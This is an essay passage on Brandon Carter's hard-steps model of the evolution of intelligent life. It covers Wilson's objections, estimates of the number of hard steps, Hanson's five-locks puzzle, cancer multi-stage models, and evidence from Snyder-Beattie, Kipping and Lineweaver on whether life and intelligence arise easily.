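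But Carter described civilisations like ours as "exceedingly rare", which is a much stronger claim than "less likely than not". If τ were a trillion years, one suitable planet in a hundred would still produce observers, so a galaxy with a billion such planets would have observers on ten million of them. For a single step to account for the whole of Hanson's limit of one in 10²², τ would have to be about 10³² years. The date of our arrival is equally compatible with both values.

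### Wilson's objections

In 1994 Patrick Wilson criticised the argument in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, summarise his objections and quote his central passage. Wilson points out that τ is a statistical quantity, an average over many possible histories, while we have only one history, which we did not choose at random. From a single case, he writes, we cannot "conclude much at all" about τ. In particular, we cannot rule out that τ is much shorter than T.

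This is wrong as a general rule about single cases. Suppose a friend tells you that buses turn up at random, every ten minutes on average, and you wait seven and a half hours for one. You have seen only one bus, but you can be sure your friend was mistaken, because the probability of waiting at least 45 times the average is e⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The probability is the same if τ is a hundred million years and observers take 4.5 billion years to arrive. We did not choose our case at random, but this makes little difference, because with such a short τ nearly every suitable planet would produce observers, and nearly all of them would be early. The Earth scientist Andrew Watson accepted the same principle in work on critical steps in evolution. According to Centauri Dreams' *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos* (2008), he held that an early arrival would have suggested that intelligent life evolves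 fairly easily, "even with a sample of one".

Wilson's case is stronger if we drop the assumption of a constant chance per year. If observers usually take a few hundred million years to evolve, but some feature of one planet in ten delays them by billions of years, then our late arrival would have a probability of around a tenth, instead of 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and we could not rule out the short case. Carter's rejection of the short case therefore depends on his remark that he could think of no reason for a long delay on Earth. Others have since proposed several reasons.

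Wilson's point about single cases is also sound for the choice Carter made in advance, between a τ of about T and a much longer one, because one arrival date tells us almost nothing about which is right. But Wilson aimed the objection at the rejection of a short τ, where it is weakest.

According to Ćirković and colleagues, he also complains that, by Carter's own argument, we should be very surprised to have appeared so long before the Sun's end. This is a mistake if there is only one hard step, because arrival dates are then spread evenly over the window, and the chance of arriving by 4.5 billion years out of 10 is about 45 per cent. With ten hard steps the chance would be 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 3,000, and the complaint would be fair. But Carter noticed this himself, which is why he allowed for no more than one or two hard steps.

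Wilson also denied that Carter was entitled to reduce the possibilities to three cases. Much shorter, about equal and much longer do roughly cover every value of τ, but the problem is treating the middle case as small. Ćirković and colleagues press this objection further, asking how many orders of magnitude the middle case covers and whether τ can take any value from zero to infinity. The answers determine which of the first two rows in the table of priors applies.

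They add that coincidences between unrelated quantities are common. One of their examples comes from the cosmologist James Peebles, who noted in a textbook that his body gives off about as much energy per kilogram as the brightest stable star. But anyone who compares enough pairs of quantities will find some that match, so the example doesn't show how often a given pair will. Whitmire's comparison of half-lives with the Earth's year is a better guide, and only about 1 per cent of those half-lives matched to within a factor of ten. Half-lives vary enormously, though, and nobody knows whether τ could vary as much.

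Carter's own paper contains a more awkward example. He calculated how long mammals would take to change by accumulating neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm, and got a time comparable with the whole history of life on Earth. He called this "a rather striking coincidence" and could think of no explanation for it. He did not believe neutral change was the main route to human beings, so the figure is not an estimate of τ. But it is a biological timescale close to the Sun's lifetime for no known reason, and he accepted this coincidence a few pages after dismissing another of the same kind as too unlikely.

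Finally, Wilson considered the anthropic part of the argument almost trivial, and Earman likewise sees nothing in it beyond the ordinary rule that one should use all the evidence. The principle may be trivial, but it has a large effect on the numbers. It removes a penalty of 64 to one against a τ of a trillion years, and for longer times the penalty would grow in proportion to τ.

Bostrom addresses Wilson's objections in one sentence of a footnote, saying that they do not concern Carter's basic anthropic method and so need no answer in his book. That is reasonable in a book about method, but it leaves the objections to Carter's conclusion unanswered.

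## How many hard steps were there, and does their timing show how hard they were?

Carter's argument from our late arrival needs only one hard step, but evolution may well have needed several. If it did, planets that complete them all tend to do so late in the period when they are habitable. We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from how much of that period Earth has left, but the same mathematics implies that we can't tell from the timing how hard any of them was.

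### The power law

Suppose two hard steps have to happen in order, with expected times τ₁ and τ₂ that are both much longer than the window T. As with a single hard step, the probability density of each wait is nearly flat across the window, at about 1/τ₁ for the first and 1/τ₂ for the second. Evolution completes both steps by time t if the two waits, t₁ and t₂, add up to less than t. On a graph of t₁ against t₂, the pairs that meet this condition fill a triangle of area t²/2. The chance of finishing by t is this area times the two densities, or about t²/(2τ₁τ₂).

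With n steps, the triangle becomes a shape in n dimensions with a volume of tⁿ/n!, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. So the chance is:

P(all n steps by t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

Doubling the time doubles the chance of completing one hard step, but multiplies the chance of completing five by 32.

We then divide by the chance of success within T, as before, which is the same formula with T in place of t:

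P(all n steps by t | success within T) ≈ (t/T)ⁿ

The expected times and n! appear identically in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. The result depends only on the number of hard steps and the fraction of the window used. The probability density for finishing at time t is n × tⁿ⁻¹/Tⁿ. Carter derived the power law in 1983 from a simpler model with independent, equally hard steps, and noted that it would still hold if the steps had to occur in order and differed in difficulty.

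The flat densities also explain how the steps are spaced. Any set of n waits that fits into the window is as likely as any other. The time left over after the last step is one more piece, and the n + 1 pieces together add up to T. Since nothing distinguishes one piece from another, each has the same average length, T/(n + 1). You would get the same result by breaking a stick at n random points. On average, then:

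- step r happens at rT/(n + 1)
- the last step happens at nT/(n + 1)
- T/(n + 1) remains after the last step

These are only averages, and the timing on any one planet could be far from them. With four hard steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, the average time remaining is 1.1 billion years, but the standard deviation is 0.9 billion.

### Carter's one or two steps

In 1983, Carter thought that the Earth had about half of its 10-billion-year window left. If there were n hard steps, the chance of completing them all in the first half is (1/2)ⁿ. This is 50 per cent for one step, 25 per cent for two, 12.5 per cent for three, 3 per cent for five and 0.1 per cent for ten. Carter used a rougher rule, that the time left should be around T/n, and concluded that there had been at most two hard steps. His lower limit of one follows from his argument that τ is much longer than T.

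The upper limit is less firm than it looks. If we use the probability density of arriving exactly halfway through, one step and two steps fit equally well, three fit three quarters as well, and five fit about a third as well. Ten steps fit only 2 per cent as well, and thirty are worse than one by a factor of about 18 million. Carter's figures were therefore evidence against a long series of hard steps, but they hardly distinguished two from three.

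Carter had expected a long series. The fossil record seemed to him to show a steady run of advances, such as the placenta, which would make sense if there had been several tens of hard steps. He saw two ways to resolve the conflict. The window might be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, because some unforeseen overheating or cooling would have made the Earth uninhabitable soon anyway. Or most of the supposed advances might have been either easier than they looked or unnecessary. He saw no obvious reason, for instance, why a civilisation could not have arisen among egg-laying animals. He preferred the second explanation and called the first "ad hoc".

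### A shorter future

The first explanation soon gained support. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting calculated that land plants have only about 0.9 billion years left. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) describe the mechanism in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*. As the Sun brightens, the Earth warms and rocks weather faster. Weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air until there is too little for plants to grow.

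Carter's 2007 preprint, published in a journal in 2008, used a 6-billion-year window because of this forecast, which would mean that five sixths of the window has passed. The last of n hard steps should come, on average, when a fraction n/(n + 1) of the window has passed, which is five sixths when n is five. Carter gave a range of four to eight steps and thought six was perhaps the best fit. Partly because of fossil dates, he settled on five steps if our evolution took place entirely on Earth, or six if life began on Mars.

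Dividing the time elapsed before the last step by the time remaining after it also gives a rough estimate of n, because the average time before that step is n times the average time after it. Watson's best guess in *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life and Intelligence* (2008) was four steps, with fewer than ten as the limit. According to McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, Watson's window ran from 4 billion years ago, when heavy bombardment by asteroids was ending, to a billion years from now, which gives a ratio of four.

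The table uses a window of 5.5 billion years, with 4.5 billion behind us and 1 billion ahead. The last column compares the likelihood of our actual date with its likelihood if there were five hard steps.

| Hard steps (n) | Average date of last step (billion years) | Average time remaining (billion years) | Likelihood of our date, relative to n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 0.73 |
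| 3 | 4.13 | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4.40 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

A remaining time of one billion years lies between the averages for four and five steps, but the last column shows that this is weak evidence for either number. Two steps and ten steps each fit our date about three quarters as well as five do, and even a single hard step fits nearly half as well. The likelihood doesn't fall to a fifth of its peak until there are about twenty steps. Carter rightly warned that the match "should not in itself be taken too seriously".

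Mills and colleagues found that every estimate they surveyed after Carter's first was above two hard steps. Most of these estimates depend on the same forecast of when the Earth will become uninhabitable, which may be wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Graham and colleagues point to recent evidence that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed. In that case, the fall in carbon dioxide slows and temporarily reverses, and plants survive until the heat kills them, up to 1.86 billion years from now. Dividing the 4.4 billion years of habitability so far by 1.86 billion gives about 2.4 hard steps. But their simulations cover a wide range of assumptions about weathering, and the shortest future they found, about half a billion years, would give nearly nine. Carter had already written that two steps would be a better bet if the Earth turned out to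 have 2 billion years or more left.

Other intervals can give very different answers. Hanson and colleagues tried two, using a window of 5.4 billion years. If each interval is an average one, the 1.1 billion years that they thought remained implies 3.9 hard steps, and the roughly 0.4 billion years between the Earth becoming habitable and life appearing implies 12.5. They took these results to suggest a middle estimate of at least six.

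The second figure deserves little weight. With only four hard steps, the first would happen within 0.4 billion years on about a quarter of successful planets, so an interval that short is not very surprising. The calculation also assumes that the origin of life was a hard step. If it was easy, the interval depends on how long life usually takes to start, not on the number of hard steps.

In a 1998 essay, Hanson used the fossil record to propose seven to nine hard steps, and predicted that the window would close in about 0.3 billion years. That estimate now looks too short, but this doesn't refute his count, because with eight hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, a fifth of the planets that completed them all would still have at least a billion years left when they finished.

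### Five locks

Hanson used a puzzle about locks to explain why the timing of hard steps does not depend on how hard they are. You have one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trial and error. The first has one dial with ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The chance of opening all five within the hour is about one in 10,000. But suppose a great many people try, and we look only at those who succeed.

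| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time in successful runs (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | – | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take nearly their usual time. The two hardest take 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other, and another 0.24 hours is left at the end. The lock with three dials is a borderline case because its expected time is the whole hour, and it takes slightly less time than each of the two hardest.

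In successful runs, the hardest lock takes about as long on average as the second hardest. As with the lottery, longer odds make success rarer without changing when it comes, and the need to leave time for the other locks limits both in the same way. If you replaced the 100-hour lock with one that took 100,000 hours, successful runs would become about a thousand times rarer, but you could not tell the two sets of successes apart by their timing.

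The same applies to evolution. If one hard step took a billion years and another took half a billion, we cannot infer that the first was harder. A very short interval does suggest that a step was easy. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, for example, the chance that a particular one took less than 10 million years is about 1 per cent. A long interval is compatible with any difficulty above a certain level, and also with an easy step that happened to be slow.

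The dates may help us estimate how many steps were hard, but not how hard each one was, and the number of hard steps is a poor guide to how improbable we are. If there were five hard steps, each with an expected time of ten times the window, about 8 planets in 100 million would complete them. If each expected time were a thousand times the window, only about 8 in 10¹⁸ would, yet the steps would happen at the same average times on the planets that completed them. A single step with an expected time of 10²⁰ windows would be rarer than either. Graham and colleagues, who reduce the estimate to two or three steps, therefore add that intelligent life could still be extremely rare even if there was only one. To find out how much of the Great Filter lies in our past, we would need evidence of difficulty other than the dates.

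### The same mathematics in cancer research

Hanson and colleagues point out that cancer researchers were using this model thirty years before Carter. A cell has to acquire several mutations to become cancerous, and each takes far longer on average than a human lifetime. But a body has about 3 × 10¹³ cells, so it is fairly common for one cell to acquire all of them. Similarly, a rare series of steps may be completed somewhere if there are enough planets.

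*The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) describes earlier studies which found that the cancer death rate rose with about the sixth power of age between 25 and 74. If a cell needs k changes to become cancerous, the chance of cancer by a given age grows as age to the power k, and the rate per year grows as age to the power k − 1. A sixth power therefore suggests seven changes. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the full formula, in which the individual mutation rates affect only a constant multiplier, so the shape of the curve depends on the number of changes, as in Carter's model.

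Cancer researchers can measure the power directly because they have thousands of deaths at different ages, while anyone studying the evolution of intelligence has a single arrival date. They also know how many people never get cancer, and can use this to estimate the constant, which reflects how improbable the changes are together. To do the same for evolution, we would have to examine planets where it stalled, and nobody has found any.

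Even with so much data, the power did not determine the number of changes. Armitage and Doll (1957), in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution*, offered an alternative to their earlier explanation. Ashley (1969), in *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis*, summarises it as explaining the same death rates with only two changes, or "hits". In this version, cells with the first change multiply faster than their neighbours, so there are more and more cells in which the second can occur. A steep rise with age can therefore come from many changes at constant rates or from a few that become more likely over time. Something similar could be true of evolution if a growing variety of species gave later steps more chances to occur.

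### Delays, one-chance steps and setbacks

Carter's model contains only trial-and-error steps. Hanson and colleagues worked out what happens if evolution also involves other kinds of steps.

A delay is a fixed wait, such as a slow chemical change that has to finish before life can go further. It reduces the time available for the hard steps but doesn't change the power law. If the delays add up to D, the average time remaining becomes (T − D)/(n + 1), and we should subtract D from the elapsed time before estimating n. If 4.5 billion years have passed and one billion remain, the shortcut gives 4.5 hard steps with no delay, 2.5 with a delay of 2 billion years, and one with a delay of 3.5 billion. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson makes the same correction for a single hard step, applying Carter's model to the Earth's window minus the delays. Geologists would have to determine how long such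 delays actually lasted.

A one-chance step can be tried only once. Hanson's example is getting the right kind of star system, which can happen only when the system forms. If the chance of passing is q, then q multiplies both the probability of finishing by t and the probability of finishing by T, so it cancels from their ratio. The step therefore adds nothing to n and has no effect on the dates. If only one planet in a trillion passed, those that did would follow the same timetable as if all of them had. Dates are even less useful here than they are for hard steps, because they give no hint that a one-chance step took place.

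A single step may count as several in the power law. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right combination of body parts, such as an eye, a hand and a stomach. If the number of available designs for each part grows steadily, and new species combine them at random, the chance of getting all three right by time t grows as t³, so this step counts as three. Even a precise estimate of n, the power in that law, might therefore be larger than the number of separate events in the history of life. *New Hard Steps Results*, a post by Hanson, reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the equal-spacing result to steps whose chance of success rises in proportion to the time spent on them, and to evolution along branching paths.

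The model also assumes that life never loses a step once it has achieved it. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) instead allow catastrophes to undo earlier steps. Life may then have to reach the next step before a catastrophe sets it back, so the planets that end up with observers will often be those where the steps came in quick succession. Hard steps can therefore occur in clusters, and they conclude that earlier estimates of the number of hard steps may be too low. If catastrophes do more damage to complex life than to simple life, the steps should also come faster towards the present.

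## Do the dates of past transitions fit the model?

Carter's model also predicts that if several changes in our ancestry were hard steps, they would fall fairly evenly across the habitable window. Geologists can date some of these changes. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues used such dates to estimate how long each change would take on average. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude". The dates fit the model reasonably well, but most of those orders of magnitude come from the prior.

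### Four transitions

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues picked four transitions that they think were necessary for our evolution and whose difficulty is still very uncertain. They left out multicellular life, which seems to have evolved independently more than 40 times. In the table below, eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and the dates come from their main four-step example.

| Event | Billion years ago | Billion years since the previous event |
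|---|---|---|
| Earth becomes habitable | 4.2 | – |
| Origin of life | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Eukaryotes | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Human intelligence | 0 | 1.2 |
| End of the window | 1.0 in the future | 1.0 |

If all four were hard steps, the five intervals would average 1.04 billion years. The actual intervals range from 0.4 to 2.0 billion years, which is a normal spread for a period divided at four random points. The shortest interval would be 0.4 billion years or less about 86 per cent of the time, and the longest would be 2.0 billion years or more about 69 per cent of the time.

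The fit depends on which dates we use. Sex may be nearly as old as eukaryotes, and life may have begun almost as soon as there were oceans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a version with a window of 5.8 billion years in which each of these two steps took only 0.1 billion years. Four hard steps would produce two intervals that short only about 3 per cent of the time, so if those dates are right, at least one of the two steps was probably easy.

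A good fit doesn't show that the steps were hard, either. To estimate that, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave each step its own expected time, τ, and worked out the likelihood of the observed intervals t₁, t₂ and so on. As in the case of a single step, they divided by the chance of finishing within the window T:

likelihood = [(1/τ₁)e^(−t₁/τ₁) × … × (1/τₙ)e^(−tₙ/τₙ)] / P(all n steps within T)

When every τ is very long, the likelihood of the dates levels off at n!/Tⁿ, and making the steps even longer barely changes it. Suppose there are two steps, the origin of life after 0.4 billion years and intelligence 3.8 billion years later. These dates are about 2.6 times as likely if life takes 0.4 billion years on average and only intelligence is extremely hard as they are if both steps are extremely hard. This is weak evidence that the origin of life was easier.

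### Where the very long times come from

The dates can't be used to distinguish long expected times from longer ones, so the result depends on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a log-uniform prior for the expected time of each step, from about five minutes (a very fast doubling time for bacteria) to 10¹⁹ years. They report that with two steps, over 90 per cent of the posterior probability (the probability after taking the dates into account) falls on expected times that would give the Earth less than a 1 per cent chance of producing observers. With three steps, they report that over 90 per cent falls on times that would make this chance less than 10⁻¹².

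Some of these figures can't be right. If no step takes longer than 10¹⁹ years on average, the chance of completing two of them in 5.2 billion years is at least 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Yet the published table puts 32 per cent of the probability below 10⁻²⁴. The published percentages do match the stated prior if the thresholds are powers of e, which is about 2.7, instead of powers of ten. Here is what an approximate recalculation with powers of ten gives, for the two steps above and for three steps including eukaryotes:

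| Chance of observers within the window | Two steps, published | Two steps, recalculated | Three steps, published | Three steps, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 97% | 93% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Below 10⁻¹² | 75% | 20% | 94% | 60% |
| Below 10⁻²⁴ | 32% | 0% | 70% | 2% |

Under this prior, it still follows that observers are unlikely on a planet like ours, but there is much less reason to think they are astronomically unlikely.

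Even the first row depends heavily on the prior. Without the dates, the two-step prior already puts about 52 per cent of the probability on chances below 1 in 100. The dates raise this to 93 per cent by ruling out short expected times, but the prior determines how the probability is spread among the long ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by lowering the cap on the expected times. By their figures, the cap would have to fall to about 63 billion years before half of the probability was on a chance of observers above 1 per cent, and they consider such low caps unrealistic. With powers of ten, the cap only has to fall to roughly 2 trillion years, which still seems low for processes nobody understands, but not absurd.

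They defend high caps with combinatorial examples. If a step needs one particular combination of N yes-or-no features, and nothing favours partial combinations, each random try has a 2⁻ᴺ chance of success, or about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred features. A protein of 300 units has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, and it folds in seconds only because evolution has selected sequences that fold easily. There was no such selection before life began. These examples are a good reason to take immense expected times seriously, and they would justify a cap well above 10¹⁹ years, but they don't show that any of the four steps worked this way.

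### What would change the result

Finding a second, independent origin of life would make the most difference. If life takes 10¹⁹ years to start on average, the chance of another start within 4 billion years is 4 in 10 billion. Such a discovery would therefore make very long average times lose nearly all their probability.

Evidence that life began very quickly would have a similar effect. If we knew that it began within 10 million years of the Earth becoming habitable, that date would be nearly a hundred times as likely if the expected time were 10 million years than if it were extremely long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say in one place that a start within 5 million years would be fast enough to show that the origin of life is not extremely rare, and in another that tens of millions would be enough. But either discovery would be evidence only about the origin of life, and the evolution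 of eukaryotes or intelligence could still be as improbable as before.

A much longer window would affect every step. Two hard steps have a 65 per cent chance of finishing within the first 4.2 billion years of a 5.2-billion-year window, assuming they finish at all. If the window were ten times longer, the chance would fall to 0.7 per cent, and our date would become strong evidence against two hard steps.

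Other changes matter less. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed the origin of life to have taken anything from no time to 900 million years, the probability that the rates give observers a reasonable chance of arising rose from 4 to 16 per cent in a model with life and eukaryotes. When they assumed that the last two steps could occur only after oxygen and land animals appeared, fast rates became more plausible, but very slow ones remained possible. Adopting SIA, by contrast, reversed the conclusion, because it favours rates that produce many observers.

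### Did life begin easily?

People most often use timing as evidence about the origin of life, because life seems to have appeared so early. Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth*, compare its origin to winning a daily lottery with unknown odds. They consider a gambler picked at random from a group who all won within twelve days. If this gambler won in the first three days, the odds of winning are probably good, since with long odds the group's first wins would be spread evenly over the twelve days.

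They put the time life took at 600 million years or less, and assumed that it could have taken up to twice as long. Let q be the chance of life starting in the first 600 million years. Among planets where it starts within 1.2 billion years, the share that manage it in the first half is:

q / [1 − (1 − q)²] = 1 / (2 − q)

They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that life starts on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets over a billion years old. But the formula's value ranges only from 1/2, when life hardly ever starts, to 1, when it always does, so an early start can favour the view that life starts easily by at most two to one. Most of the 13 per cent comes from the prior, which made every value of q between 0 and 1 equally probable. With that prior alone, the lower limit is already 9.75 per cent at the same confidence, so the early start raised it by about three percentage points.

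Spiegel and Turner made this criticism in general terms, and examined a selection effect that Lineweaver and Davis had discussed but thought marginal. If observers need billions of years to evolve after life begins, they can only find themselves on planets where life began fairly early. Even if life hardly ever starts, all observers would still find that it started early on their own planet. The early start then favours an easy origin by at most a factor equal to the time available for life to start divided by the time it took.

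The answer depends heavily on how long observers need to evolve after life begins. If life had 0.9 billion years to start and took up to 0.8 billion, the ratio of time available to time taken is only 1.1. If it had 3 billion years and took 0.2 billion, the ratio is 15. In the second case, a log-uniform prior from one start per trillion years to one per million leaves a 12 per cent chance that life takes over a billion years on average. If the prior allows rates as low as one in 10³¹ years, that chance rises to more than a third. Brewer (2008) had already reached much the same view in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, arguing that the early start is some evidence that life is common but does not rule out life having begun only once in the history of the universe.

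The physicist Flambaum went further in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth"*, arguing that if about ten crucial steps separate the first cell from humans, each step has only a short time to occur. This applies to the origin of life too, however improbable it is. The early start is therefore evidence about the number of later steps, but hardly about the first one. Lineweaver and Davis replied in *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis* that life had to begin long before us, but not necessarily quickly. If it had started a billion years later, we might have appeared a billion years later too.

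The strength of this reply depends on how much time is left. Lineweaver and Davis assumed about 2 billion years, give or take 1 billion. They pointed out that this was some twenty times as long as life seemed to have taken to begin, whereas a hard step should on average take about as long as the time left over. If only 0.9 billion years are left, a delay of a billion years would have left too little time for intelligent life to evolve. Even so, a start after 0.1 billion years would look rather fast for a hard step.

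### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long later evolution takes. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated it as a second unknown, so the dates inform the estimates for both steps. The resulting formula for comparing a fast origin of life with a slow one is simple and follows from the mathematics in the last section.

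Suppose first that life starts almost at once and a single hard step then leads to observers. The density for arriving at our date t is 1/T. If the origin of life is also hard, there are two hard steps and the density is 2t/T². The origin is then equally likely to fall anywhere before t, so the chance that it fell in the first t_L years is t_L/t. Dividing one case by the other gives:

odds for a fast origin = (1/T) / [(2t/T²) × (t_L/t)] = T / (2t_L)

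Kipping showed that these are minimum odds, because the odds of a fast origin rise if the later step is easier. With T at 5.3 billion years, the odds were 2.8 to one using microfossils from about 3.5 billion years ago, and 8.7 to one using disputed traces of carbon from 4.1 billion years ago. For intelligence, Kipping compared the case in which it hardly ever evolves with the whole range of possibilities and found odds of only about three to two in favour of rarity, which is consistent with how little can be inferred from one arrival date.

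The estimated date of the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends, has since moved earlier. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (2024), Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues estimate that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They compared genes that had duplicated before that ancestor lived, and used fossils and isotopes to convert the differences between the copies into dates. The ancestor had around 2,600 proteins, much like a modern bacterium, so life must have begun earlier still.

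Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, put this date into the formula and got odds of 13 to one, just over the usual threshold of ten for "strong" evidence. The odds stay above 11 however long the Earth remains habitable. If an unknown civilisation had arisen 535 million years ago, the odds would fall only to ten. If life began on Mars and travelled here, the odds are about nine.

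All these checks keep a single step between the origin of life and observers, and that is the assumption that matters most. With more hard steps afterwards, a hard origin has to come earlier on average, so an early date is less surprising. Extending the formula to several later hard steps gives:

| Earliest evidence of life | Date (billion years ago) | One later hard step (Kipping) | Two | Four |
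|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils | 3.47 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Stromatolites (layered mats built by microbes) | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Carbon isotopes | 4.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 | 8.9 | 5.6 |

So the evidence counts as "strong" only if later evolution contained just one hard step. Later hard steps weaken the inference, as Flambaum argued, but he was wrong that they remove it. Even with four, the common ancestor's date favours an easy origin of life by more than five to one.

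The formula also assumes that life could have started at any time in the window. Lineweaver and Davis noted that if life needed conditions found only during the bombardment of the young Earth, it would have started early on every inhabited planet. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found the same pattern in models with evolutionary dead ends, where a hard step must happen before some competing change makes it impossible. If the opportunity lasted only 0.5 billion years, a start within the first 0.2 billion would favour an easy origin by at most 2.5 to one.

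Kipping warns that the date of the common ancestor may not survive further scrutiny. At the late end of its range, the odds fall to about 8.4 even with one later step. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, notes that some molecular clocks date oxygen-producing photosynthesis to between 3.5 and 3.2 billion years ago, while most of the geological evidence suggests 3.2 to 2.8 billion. If those clocks date photosynthesis too early, molecular clocks might date the common ancestor too early as well.

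Kipping avoided log-uniform priors because nobody can choose their limits objectively, and compared only the two extremes, a very fast origin and a very slow one. This makes the odds independent of the prior within each case, but we still need prior odds between the cases. Someone who considers a slow origin a hundred times more plausible on chemical grounds should still favour it by almost eight to one after taking the evidence of the common ancestor into account. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start doesn't rule out pessimistic views of life's abundance. They also show that Brewer's 2008 formula is compatible with a simplified version of Kipping's. Brewer's formula takes the present date as known beforehand, while Kipping's counts it as evidence.

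The dates therefore moderately support the view that life starts easily on planets like the early Earth, but Kipping points out that such planets might be rare.

### If the first step was easy

An easy origin of life would remove one candidate from the past filter without making the rest of it smaller. In Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's simulations, if life begins quickly, the remaining hard steps spread out over the rest of the window. Three hard steps in a window of 5.2 billion years would occur, on average, 1.3, 2.6 and 3.9 billion years after it opens. Eukaryotes, sex and intelligence appeared at 2.4, 3.0 and 4.2 billion years, which is close enough to those averages.

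Lineweaver and Davis saw no conflict with Carter here. Life may be common and intelligent life rare, and nothing in Carter's argument requires the hard step to be the first one. The dates of the later steps are consistent with those steps being improbable enough to make up the part of the Great Filter that the origin of life no longer accounts for. But the dates would look the same if the later steps were only moderately hard, and more of the filter would then have to lie elsewhere, possibly in our future.

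### Would life elsewhere need the same steps?

All these estimates concern the steps our own ancestors took. Charles Lineweaver, who had argued in 2002 that life is probably common, objected in a review of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' work that there is no evidence these transitions must happen elsewhere. Robin Hanson replied in a letter, which *Inference* published in 2022 with Lineweaver's response.

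In his first argument, Hanson treats the Earth as a sample. Let R be the chance that a planet produces life at our stage, which varies from planet to planet. Planets with a high R succeed more often, so a successful planet such as ours probably has a higher R than most. If R follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the Earth's value has a one in 500 chance of lying more than about three standard deviations from the median for successful planets. So if success was unlikely even here, it should be unlikely on most other planets.

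Lineweaver answered that there is no general group of "advanced life" to which R could apply. Any group broad enough to include aliens ought to include our closest relatives, such as chimpanzees, and nobody counts them as advanced. Species on separate continents evolved for tens of millions of years without producing anything like human intelligence. Lineweaver thinks asking how often humans evolve elsewhere makes as little sense as asking how often Asian elephants do.

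This seems to define the group too narrowly. Aliens don't have to resemble us to build radio telescopes or settle other stars, and the Great Filter concerns anything that could expand through space, whatever its ancestry. Chimpanzees are more closely related to us than any alien could be, but they can't do this. Lineweaver's examples are also a reason to think that technological species are rare, as Hanson concluded.

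Lineweaver's original objection is harder to answer. R covers every route to a civilisation, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated only the chance of ours. They reply that if some other route were much easier, most observers would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. This is a fair argument against a single easy route, but it does not rule out many hard ones. They mention Carl Sagan's argument that many unlikely paths can together make intelligence likely. If there were a million other routes, each as improbable as ours, civilisations would be about a million times more common than the estimate for our route suggests, and the dates in our fossil record could be the same.

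Hanson's second argument avoids this problem because it doesn't use the dates. Suppose that a planet at our stage has at least a one in a million chance of soon producing a civilisation visible across its galaxy. We see no such civilisation among the 200 billion or so stars in the Milky Way. Hanson cautiously allowed for an expected number of up to a thousand, and still found that fewer than one star in 200 can have a planet that has reached our stage. With an expected number of three, which would leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, the limit is about one star in 70,000.

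This argument covers every possible route, including ones that no organism on Earth has taken. But it assumes a likelihood that a civilisation at our stage will expand, so it cannot also show how much of the filter is still ahead of us.

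## Could slow changes on Earth or in the galaxy explain our late arrival?

Carter rejected the idea that observers usually evolve quickly because he could think of no reason why our own arrival should have been greatly delayed. Earth scientists have suggested several possible reasons. In a paper published in February 2025, Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Each transition on the way to humans could have been likely once conditions on Earth allowed it, but those conditions took billions of years to develop. If so, our late arrival reflects how slowly the planet changed, and we cannot use it to show that our evolution was improbable.

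### Five steps and their windows

Mills and colleagues took the five most popular candidates from eight published lists of hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, many-celled animals and *Homo sapiens*. They asked what conditions each step needed and when the Earth first provided them. Each step has its own window of habitability, which can be much shorter than that of the planet as a whole.

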